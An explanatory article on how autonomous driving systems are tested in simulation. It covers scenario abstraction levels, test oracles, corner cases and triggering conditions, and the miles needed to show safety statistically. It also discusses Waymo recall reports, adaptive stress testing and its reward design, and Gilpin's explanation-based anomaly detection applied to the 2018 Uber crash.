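# Using explanations in a feedback loop to find corner cases that simulation misses in autonomous driving testing

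## What is a corner case, and how is a self-driving system tested in simulation?

An autonomous driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human at the wheel. Companies test these systems on public roads, on test tracks and, to a large extent, in simulation, where a program generates a road with traffic and the driving software reacts to it. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift away from relying on road driving to 2016, when Kalra and Paddock showed that proving safety statistically would take an impractical amount of driving. From about 2017, engineers began to select the situations that matter and test those instead.

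Simulated tests contain mainly the situations their builders thought to include, so they can miss corner cases. To find more of these cases, testers can start from failures and near misses. They work out why the system failed or nearly failed, identify the condition that strained it, build new tests around that condition, change the system and test it again. This process is a feedback loop in which the explanation of each failure or near miss guides the new tests and the changes to the system.

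### The system under test

Most driving systems consist of separate modules. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning computes a path and a speed for the ego vehicle (the car that the system drives). Control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end system instead uses a single neural network to map sensor data directly to driving actions.

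*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, of whom 80% worked on modular systems and 20% on end-to-end ones. More than half of the sample came from research institutes, so the split is only a rough guide to what companies build. The difference between the designs matters a good deal for explaining failures. If a modular car hits a pedestrian, a tester can open the list of objects that perception passed to planning and check whether the pedestrian was on it. A single end-to-end network may have no such list. None of the end-to-end testers in the survey reported white-box testing, which requires full access to the system's internal workings, but half reported partial access.

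The system under test can be the whole driving software or one part of it, such as the object detector. Results for one part do not necessarily apply to the whole. For example, the detector may miss a cyclist for a single frame without changing how the car drives.

### From a sentence to a runnable scenario

A scenario describes a road, its users, the weather and how these change over time. ISO 34501, a vocabulary for test scenarios (ISO, 2022), gives a simple example in which the ego vehicle approaches at a preset speed, a pedestrian starts to cross, and the vehicle should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has reached the other side. Before a simulator can run this scenario, a person or program has to fill in the numbers.

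Engineers usually do this in stages. Menzel and colleagues (2018) proposed three levels of detail in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. *SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical tool for modelling scenarios, illustrates them with a right turn. The functional scenario is a plain-language description of the ego vehicle turning right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical scenario turns this into parameters with ranges, here a lane 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, a car moving at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and a bicycle at 0.8 to 1.2. The concrete scenario, which the simulator runs, fixes a value for each parameter, such as a lane width of 3.0 metres, a car speed of 1.3 metres per second and a bicycle speed of 1.0.

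The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with each added parameter. In steps of 0.1, those three ranges give 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 combinations, and a fourth parameter with ten settings raises the total to 6,050. With dozens of parameters, testers can't run every combination, so they have to sample or search.

ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for writing scenarios called OpenSCENARIO, has since added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical one. An abstract scenario is a formal description of what should happen that software can read, such as an emergency vehicle cutting in from the right on any road with at least two lanes. Software can then generate many concrete cases from it, on different maps and with different vehicles. The constraints also rule out impossible combinations. For example, a car driving at a steady 5 km/h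 for two seconds covers a little under three metres, so a scenario with any other distance is impossible.

ASAM uses "scenario space" to mean the free dimensions of one logical scenario. In a wider sense, the term means everything that a given simulator and its settings can produce. The wider sense is the one that matters for rare failures, because no search of the space can find a situation outside it.

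### Deciding what counts as a failure

Every automated test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a run counts as a failure. The obvious rule is that a run fails if a collision occurs. ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers* calls such a rule an "observer condition" and gives a stricter example, in which a run fails if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below one metre while the ego vehicle is moving faster than 10 km/h.

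The choice of oracle limits what testers can find. A rule that counts only collisions will pass a car that brakes hard on an open motorway for no reason, as long as nothing hits it. A rule based on another of ASAM's examples, a vehicle that "decelerates without a reason", would catch the error, but someone would have to define "a reason" in code, which is much harder than measuring a gap.

Testers also have to choose whether the test environment responds to the system's actions. In replay, they feed the system recorded sensor data and compare its output with the recording or with human labels. Because the recording is fixed, if the system commands a hard brake, the next frame still shows the car moving at its old speed, and the test cannot show what the braking would have led to. In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what happens next, so a small steering error can grow until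 the car leaves its lane. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for corner cases, notes that real recordings keep visual realism but give limited control over rare hazards, whereas simulation gives that control but introduces a gap between the simulated and real domains. The resulting difference in the system's behaviour is usually called the sim-to-real gap.

Simulations often combine recorded and computed behavior. In ASAM's workflow for reproducing an incident, the ego vehicle runs on its own control functions while the other road users repeat captured movements. This makes a run repeatable, which testers need to compare the system before and after a change. However, a replayed driver will not swerve when the ego vehicle does something new.

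### Corner cases and stressors

Definitions of "corner case" differ. *Corner case* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values in a scenario. An edge case involves a single rare value. Under this definition, whether a situation is a corner case doesn't depend on which car encounters it.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) instead defines a corner case relative to a system's training data. For a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather or aeroplanes, an aeroplane is a corner case because it is a new kind of object, and rain is one because the conditions differ from those in the training data. If the network is also trained on rain, rain is no longer a corner case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman similarly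 calls something an "edge case" if the training data under-represent it, however common it may be on the road.

Koopman's examples also show why combinations matter. A person, a pole and a stop sign are each ordinary and appear in any good training set, but what the car should do depends on how they are combined. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

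For testing, a corner case can be defined as a rare situation, often an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, in which a driving system may fail. A stressor is a condition in the scene or the sensor input, such as low sun or a half-hidden sign, that makes the system more likely to fail. One corner case can contain several stressors. Stressors are worth naming because the same one can appear in thousands of different scenarios.

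The closest term in safety engineering is "triggering condition", from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for hazards that arise although no component has broken. The standard defines it as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, a car on a highway brakes because its emergency braking system has mistaken a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. The standard calls the weakness in the braking system, such as inaccurate perception, a "functional insufficiency". The failure requires both, and the failure mechanism is the chain from the condition through the weakness to the car's behaviour.

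The terms "stressor" and "triggering condition" overlap, but a stressor only has to raise the chance of failure, and a tester may propose one on little evidence. ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can set off the reaction. Most of the conditions an explanation yields at first belong in that category. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* generates simulated scenarios to evaluate potential triggering conditions, such as an occluded traffic sign.

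### Once round the loop

An explanation here is an account of why the system behaved as it did. One form is a rule that states the conditions under which the system fails, such as "wet road, low sun and a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead". An attribution map is an image overlay that shows which regions of the input influenced the output. A concept-based explanation describes a network's internal activity in terms that people use, such as "traffic light" or "moving vehicle". A logical argument derives a judgement from stated premises. For example, in the argument trees in Gilpin's *Accountability Layers*, an object is a threat if it is large, moving and near. A written diagnosis gives the cause in ordinary sentences.

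Any of these can be wrong. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) considers a car that drives through a red light. If the explanation is that the light was red and the car should have stopped, engineers know to look for a fault in perception, but if it is that the light had turned green, they have nothing to correct. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the behaviour, which a plausible explanation may not do.

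In 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 filmed the car's display while using Autopilot, Tesla's assisted driving system, at more than 80 miles per hour. The display showed a steady stream of traffic lights coming from the truck ahead, which was carrying deactivated traffic lights. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car never seemed to try to stop. Gilpin later used the scene as a stress test. To illustrate the procedure, suppose another system makes the same mistake but does brake.

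The tester rebuilds the scene in a simulator, which may require modelling the cargo first. The car slows sharply behind the truck, and an oracle that checks for braking without a reason flags the run. The log shows that perception correctly reported traffic lights and that planning then slowed the car for them. Gilpin's written explanation adds the reasons a person would ignore these lights: they are on top of a truck, they are not lit, and they move at the same rate as the truck. Together, the log and the explanation suggest that the system treats anything shaped like a traffic light as a signal fixed to the road.

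That leaves at least two possible stressors, lights that move with a vehicle and unlit lights. The tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time: lit lights on the truck, unlit lights on the truck, the same truck with a tarpaulin over its load, and an ordinary junction where a power cut has darkened the signals. If the car brakes for both lit and unlit lights on the truck but not when the tarpaulin covers them, being unlit is probably not the cause. The tester then writes an abstract scenario, "a vehicle ahead carries traffic lights", and lets software vary the distance, the speed, the number of lights, their orientation and the time of day.

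Next the engineers change the system, for example by adding a check that a traffic light is stationary relative to the road before the planner responds to it, or by retraining perception on pictures of such cargo. Then they retest it on the original run, the variants, and held-out scenarios that were not used in the search or the repair. The retest should include the dark junction whatever the repair was. If an engineer had settled on "unlit lights" as the stressor and trained the system to ignore them, the car would no longer brake on the motorway, but it would drive straight through a junction during a power cut.

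Testing involves two loops. The inner loop changes the tests but not the system. Its steps are to explain a failure, name a stressor, build variants, run them, and explain what they reveal. The outer loop changes the system and then repeats the tests. ISO 21448 makes the same division, with one clause on identifying insufficiencies and triggering conditions and the next on modifying the function. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard's options for modification as better components, a restriction on what the function may do, or another suitable measure. Barring the cars from motorways would therefore count as a modification, even though it doesn't improve the software.

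Much published work stays in the inner loop. ASAM's workflow for an incident in simulation starts with logging it, continues with analysis and new scenarios, and ends with exporting the triggering conditions to a safety analysis tool. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies of finding or generating corner cases. Forty used the cases for testing and validation, ten for detecting and debugging faults, and only eight for training or optimising the driving system. Another forty did not state a purpose. The review covers the whole field, most of which does not use explanations, and it did not count how many studies repaired a system and retested it, so its figures are indirect evidence that much of the work stays in the inner loop.

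Stopping early is understandable, since researchers often test software they did not write and cannot change, but it leaves the harder half of the work undone. Koopman warns that training meant to fix a known edge case may not work, and speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to remove. He cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 on a school district that tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. The training failed even though everyone involved knew what the stressor was.

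## Why do simulated tests miss corner cases that happen on real roads?

Waymo traced its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software version dated August 20, 2025, in a defect report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). That version changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had rightly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

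The first known case dates from September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked in November 2026, and noted that most of the reported incidents came after it. That count doesn't show whether the fix worked, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix and nearly a year had passed since.

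Waymo's report does not specify which scenarios the company had simulated before the release, so outsiders can't tell from it why testing missed the fault. It does suggest that a test would have needed both a stopped school bus and whatever made the new prediction method infer that the car was in the way.

### Rarity

Why not simply drive until such things turn up? Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of causing a death in every mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

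(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published on November 10, 2026, puts the US death rate for the first half of the year at 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driving system's death rate is no higher, its maker would need to drive it 3 ÷ 0.0000000102 miles, or about 294 million, without a death. That would take a hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock more than 13 years. Rates from other years give similar distances. NHTSA (2026) estimated a rate of 1.10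 for 2025, which gives 273 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million from the 2013 rate in *Driving to Safety*.

These figures apply only if there are no deaths during the test. A single death raises the requirement at the 2026 rate to about 465 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which the cars would cause 96 deaths. Less severe harm can be measured over far fewer miles. They give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, and about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system does no worse.

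The derivation also assumes that *p* stays constant, but software changes break that assumption. The school bus failure, for example, appeared only with one release. Miles driven on an older version provide little evidence about a fault that the new version introduced.

Simulation gets around part of the problem. If a situation arises once in a million miles and the car fails in it one time in ten, the failure will occur on the road about once in ten million miles. In a simulator, the tester can put the car in that situation on every run. By the same rule, 30 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate there, if the runs are a fair sample of the forms the situation takes. The tester can have a simulated child run out from behind a van a thousand times overnight, then change the software and repeat all thousand runs, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails. *Generative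 AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes closed tracks as the middle option between simulation and public roads. However, a track needs a real car for each run and a dummy in place of the child.

Someone has to know which situation to build in the simulator. Many scenarios come from recordings of ordinary driving, which contain few dangerous moments. Zhou and colleagues call this shortage the "curse of rarity", a term from Liu and Feng. Rare events also take many tries to find by random sampling in the simulator, just as they do by driving. If a dangerous combination of settings has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up, it takes about three million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs is feasible with enough computers, unlike 294 million miles of driving, but random sampling can only find combinations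 that the simulator can produce.

### A closed scenario space

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. Apart from the car, the simulation contains only a two-lane road and one or two pedestrians who start to cross. At each time step, the program can change six numbers for each pedestrian: the acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, each in two directions.

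No search of this space will produce a cyclist, a parked van that hides a child, or a wet road. A pedestrian here is only a position and a velocity, so it can't represent a police officer directing traffic with hand signals. Koren and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest representative scene to compare search methods. Larger simulators contain much more, but they still can't produce a condition that is neither a parameter, nor a stored 3D model, nor something they can build from these. Testers can add missing conditions from crash records or have a generative model build new scenes. Until they do, covering 95% of the parameter space doesn't show how much of what happens on real roads has been tested.

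People easily underestimate how many forms a familiar condition can take. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two sets of failures at freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how well the cars recognised closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes under construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

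If a tester had turned the Phoenix failures into a scenario with adjustable closure signs, no setting would have produced the Bay Area failures, because that scenario lacks both the cones and the competing hazard. Waymo updated the software on all its driverless vehicles in June and resumed freeway trips. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the company issued two more recalls in November, days after California had barred its cars from freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles and were issued because cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The first problem sounds like a repeat of the spring failures, although a car can end up in a closed lane for more than one reason.

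Some variables missing from simulated tests lie outside the scene. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but so many requested checks at once that the requests piled up, and in some cases the wait for a response added to the congestion.

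An illustration with invented numbers shows how this happens. If cars send 100 requests a minute and the staff can answer 80, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. A scenario with one car, one dark junction and a prompt answer can't produce this delay, whatever values the tester gives to the weather, the traffic and the layout of the junction. The stressor is the number of other cars asking for help. (Waymo's account does not say whether the company had simulated a city-wide outage.)

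### Sensor images and physics

A condition can be in the scenario space and still reach the driving software in the wrong form. Koren and colleagues' simulated sensors added random errors to the pedestrian's true position and velocity and passed the result on, without rendering any images. The car could therefore misjudge where a pedestrian was, but it could not mistake her for a lamp post or fail to see her.

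Other simulators render camera images and lidar returns, so testers can include perception, but the images differ from real ones. To reproduce a failure caused by low sun, the simulator has to accurately model lens glare, the camera's exposure adjustment, and the loss of contrast in backlit objects. Song and colleagues mention a crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky. If a simulator draws the truck's edge slightly too sharply, the detector may find the truck every time.

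Errors in the physics can be just as serious, and are easier to quantify. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with constant deceleration *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). At 40 miles per hour, with braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, it stops in 23 metres. If the real road is slippery and allows only 0.4 times, the car needs 41 metres. The simulated test records a pass, but the real car is still doing 26 miles per hour at the point where the simulated one stopped.

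Errors of both kinds can produce failures in simulation that would not happen on the road, or hide failures that would. Testers can measure the sim-to-real gap by driving the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator and comparing the results. Although track time is expensive, they need to include a sample of the scenarios that the car passed in simulation to find the failures that the simulator missed, which are the ones that matter here. Retesting only the simulated failures would show just how many were false alarms. Shimanuki and colleagues list the sim-to-real gap among the limitations that corner case studies discuss. According to Song and colleagues, the European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use.

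Some failures, however, can be exposed without a realistic simulator. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Because the car had detected the hazard, a crude test could have skipped the images and given the planning software the input "possibly impassable water ahead". This would have exposed the faulty decision, as long as the test required the car to stop. Testers would need a realistic model of water only to find out what happened to the car next. Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles while it developed a permanent remedy.

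### Other road users

Human behaviour is hard to simulate. The simplest method is a script in which, for example, a pedestrian sets off when the car is 30 metres away and walks at a fixed speed, even if the car has stopped on the crossing in front of her. Another method draws behaviour at random around an average. In the model that Koren and colleagues used, a pedestrian's average acceleration is zero, so she tends to hold her course, and larger accelerations are less likely. They point out that real behaviour may depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention, and leave a more realistic model to later work.

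Such a random model leaves out how road users respond to each other. A real pedestrian may step off the kerb, notice the car, hesitate and step back just as the car starts to move again. The model would assign this sequence an extremely low probability because it would require several unusual accelerations to coincide. On a real street the sequence is common, because each movement is a reaction to the last. Since the simulated probability is too low, a search for likely failures will avoid this one.

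Learning behaviour from recorded traffic helps with ordinary interactions, but a model that reproduces typical drivers well may have been trained on very few who reverse down a slip road. Even a good model of people can miss a failure that depends on how the system predicts they will behave. In the school bus case, the software's own prediction about other vehicles triggered the failure. If a simulated bus stands motionless and nothing near it leads the prediction module to infer that the car is in the way, the car may wait correctly on every run.

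### Search that rewards only the outcome

If random sampling is too slow, testers can use an algorithm that searches for failures. One well-studied method is adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision avoidance systems. At each time step, the algorithm sets what happens in the environment, such as how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the sensor error is. It searches for the most likely sequence of these events that causes a collision.

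Adaptive stress testing searches for collisions by learning from a score. When Koren and colleagues applied it to a pedestrian crossing, each step before a collision subtracted log(1 + *M*) from the score, where *M* measures how far the chosen action lies from the expected one, relative to the normal spread. A collision subtracted nothing further. If time ran out without one, the run lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The large penalty pushes the algorithm to find a collision, the distance term rewards getting closer to one, and the small penalties favor likely events over unlikely ones. The algorithm doesn't need access to the internals of the driving software. Koren and colleagues tried both a tree search and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Both found collisions, but the network found more likely ones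 in fewer simulation steps.

The collisions exposed a weakness in the simulated car, which responded only to pedestrians already in the road and so could hit someone who moved quickly from the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew the driving model was unsafe, so the experiment was a fair test of whether the search could find a flaw.

But the score is flawed because it rewards a collision regardless of who is to blame, and rewards the twentieth copy of a collision as much as the first. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, showed the consequences using two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians starting from opposite sides of a crossing. A run counted as a failure if the front car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They asked for 25 failures, and all 25 were of the same kind. In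 each, the front car had stopped well short of the crossing and could not have prevented a pedestrian from then moving too close to it.

Their first remedy rewards the algorithm for finding varied failures. The further a new failure's path is from the paths of those already found, the higher the reward. With the same number of search steps, the 25 failures now included four in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. The other 15 still involved pedestrians approaching the car.

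The second remedy changes what counts as a failure. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that assigns blame for a crash. For two vehicles going in the same direction, the rules define a minimum safe distance

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*b*′

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the reaction time, *a* is the most that the rear vehicle may accelerate during it, *b* is the least it must then brake, and *b*′ is the hardest the front vehicle can brake. Similar formulas cover oncoming and sideways movement. Once a situation has become dangerous, a car behaves improperly if it does not respond as the rules require. Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run.

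They tested this with one pedestrian, drawing 1,000 sequences of events from the trained algorithm under each score. With the original score, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. With the new score, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, which is a problem an engineer can address.

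Which collisions count against the car depends on settings such as its reaction time, because these determine when a situation becomes dangerous. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With their other values, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle then has a minimum safe distance of 9 metres. A reaction time of one second would increase that to 22 metres. Corso and colleagues warn industrial users to choose these values carefully.

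They tested the two remedies separately, on a simple driving model at a single crossing, and left combining them to future work. The reward for variety also has a limit that more computing would not remove, because it compares the paths that the cars and pedestrians took. It therefore counts two failures with the same cause as different if one happens three metres further along the road, and counts failures with different causes, such as a missed detection and a late decision to brake, as the same if the vehicles follow the same paths.

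### Different results from identical runs

Adaptive stress testing returns to an earlier moment in a run by starting again and repeating every action up to that point, which works only if the same actions always lead to the same state. This is easy to arrange in a small simulator like the one at the crossing. Larger test setups often run the simulator and the driving software as separate programs that exchange messages, and the timing of the messages can depend on how busy the computer is. Random numbers without a fixed starting value and parallel calculations that finish in a different order can also change the result. Shimanuki and colleagues include reproducibility among the problems that studies report with simulation.

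Small differences can change whether a test run passes or fails. If a message arrives 50 milliseconds late and delays braking by the same amount, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second stops 56 centimetres further on. A car that should have stopped one metre from a pedestrian then stops 44 centimetres away, which is a failure under the half-metre limit that Corso and colleagues used. Small differences can also make a run pass when it would normally fail.

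Suppose that a scenario fails in 30% of identical runs. A tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and one who runs it five times has a 17% chance. The same variation can make a useless repair look successful. If the tester runs the scenario once before and once after a software change that has no effect, there is a 21% chance that the first run will fail and the second will pass. Twenty runs of each version give a much clearer answer, because a scenario that still failed 30% of the time would pass all twenty less than once in a thousand attempts.

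## What can an explanation reveal that a recorded crash does not?

Suppose that in two test runs, a car approaches a delivery van stopped in its lane at 15 metres per second and hits it. In one run, the perception system detects the van only when it is 20 metres away. The car travels 7.5 metres during its half-second reaction time, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared over the remaining 12.5 metres and hits the van at 7 metres per second. In the other run, the perception system detects the van at 60 metres, but the planner keeps switching between steering round it and staying in the lane. The car starts to brake 12.5 metres from the van and again hits it at 7 metres per second.

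The two crashes have matching records but need different follow-up tests. If the car recognised the van late, the tester should vary what makes the van hard to see, such as a low sun, a dark wall behind a dark van, or a lorry that blocks the view. If the car was slow to choose how to steer, the tester should keep the van in plain sight and vary what makes the choice hard, such as the width of the gap or a car coming up in the next lane. Making the van easier to see would fix the late recognition but not the slow choice.

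Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally in *SPHINX*, a system that uses explanations of failures to generate new tests and retrain the driving model. Let *L*(ξ) be the score that measures how badly the driving model does in scenario ξ. The mapping from ξ to *L* is many-to-one, so two scenarios can get the same score while exposing different weaknesses, and nobody can infer the weakness from the score.

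*AV-Fuzzer*, an older search tool guided by distance, tends to repeat one kind of collision, as adaptive stress testing did at the pedestrian crossing. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared it with a new method that searches from several kinds of traffic conflict. AV-Fuzzer and the new method took about the same number of steps to find their first collision (13 and 12) and found similar numbers of collisions in total (302 and 310), but AV-Fuzzer found 5 types of collision and the new method found 11.

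More types of collision do not necessarily mean more causes, though. *Dynasto* (2026) removes near-duplicates by grouping failures by what happened on the road, such as whether the other vehicle slowed in front of the ego vehicle in the same lane. Like a comparison of paths, this grouping could put the late-recognition and hesitant-steering crashes together.

Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, come closer to an explanation by including what the car did, such as whether it was accelerating or trying to slow down when it collided. Their tool links scene, action and violation in a graph and favours tests that add new links. On Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it found 98.4 distinct violations on average, against 42.4 for the best competing tool. Part of this lead arises because the comparison rewarded the kind of variety the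 tool searched for. The graph also leaves out the reasons for the car's movements. It can show that the car accelerated, but not whether it failed to detect the other vehicle or predicted that it would give way.

That answer lies inside the software, where the fault could be in many places. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study by Garcia and colleagues that sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, another driving system, into 13 root causes. It also cites Timperley and colleagues, who found that failures in robotics software often spread across several components even when the fix is in one file. *MoDitector* (2025) deals with this by attributing a collision to a module only if that module alone made an error in the period before it. This rule avoids many wrong attributions, but it excludes every crash to which two modules contributed.

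### Anomaly detection through explanations

In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) had the parts of the car generate explanations for their outputs. She took the idea from human committees, whose members monitor and can correct each other's work. The explanations are meant primarily for the machine and use a common symbolic format, so that a program can compare the camera's reports with the lidar's.

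The first of the process's three steps is to turn each subsystem's output into a short description. The camera system already produces labels such as "pedestrian". For lidar, a program finds edges in the cloud of measured points and reports, say, a large moving object. For the brakes, steering and power, which Gilpin calls tactics, the program summarises the message logs in phrases such as "moving fast, straight ahead".

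A "reasonableness monitor" then checks each description against commonsense facts and rules. One rule accepts a moving object as reasonable if it is an animal. If no rule supports a description, the monitor marks it as unreasonable, and it gives reasons either way. In an example from Gilpin's *How We Test Self-Driving Cars*, a monitor checks an object labelled as an adult pedestrian and accepts the label because adults are usually found walking on the street and the object, at 1.64 metres tall, is about the right size.

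An unreasonable description still contains some useful information. If the camera system calls the same object a vehicle and then a bicycle, its labels are unreliable, but they are good evidence that something is there. Gilpin's method therefore gives such a subsystem less weight without discarding its output.

Finally, a "synthesizer" settles disagreements using a ranked list of goals: the passengers' safety, their feeling of safety, their comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the top goal, using her rule that a threat is a large, moving object nearby. The passengers are safe between two successive moments if the car keeps the same speed and direction and no object is a threat at either moment. The synthesizer rules out an object as a threat if it finds that the object is not moving, not near, or not large. Otherwise, it treats the object as a threat and accepts the report of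 the subsystem that flagged it. The reasons form a tree, which an engineer can search afterwards to see which ones led to the conclusion.

Because the rules are explicit, their gaps are easy to see. A lorry broken down in the lane is not a threat under this definition, because it isn't moving. The goals also cover only the people in the car, so a pedestrian matters only as a large object the car might hit.

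### The Uber crash in simulation

Gilpin's main example was the crash of March 18, 2018, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Weather does not explain the crash. Although it was night, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a dry road with street lighting.

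The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB report quoted by Bus and Motorcoach News. The preliminary report, which Gilpin used, describes how the software labelled her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but the system did not alert her, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

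Gilpin and her colleagues rebuilt the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA could not show a pedestrian walking a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data by hand to reflect the bicycle's length. She also set the camera system's output to switch between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object". The three monitors then gave these results:

- **Camera:** unreasonable, because the commonsense data had nothing in common for the three labels except that such things can be in the same place.
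- **Lidar:** reasonable, because a large moving object was there and the car should avoid it.
- **Tactics:** reasonable, because the car had been going fast and straight for the last ten seconds.

The synthesizer found that the lidar object broke the rule against threats. Its output began, "The best option is to veer and slow down," and explained that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly.

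A crash record would show only that the car hit a pedestrian. This explanation also gives the tester a possible stressor, an object that stays in view while its label keeps changing. The tester could then build scenes with a cargo bicycle, a person pushing a loaded trolley, or someone carrying a ladder, and check whether the car slows down whichever label it assigns.

But the explanation leaves out the disabled brakes. The tactics monitor checked only how the car had been moving, which gave it no basis for flagging a problem. At a steady 43 miles per hour, the speed in the preliminary report, the car would have been 25 metres from Herzberg 1.3 seconds before impact. Braking from that point at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, with no delay, would have cut the impact speed to about 11 miles per hour. A tester who built scenes only around changing labels might never examine the decision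 to suppress braking. That decision needs its own test, in which the car recognises the danger late and the driver does nothing.

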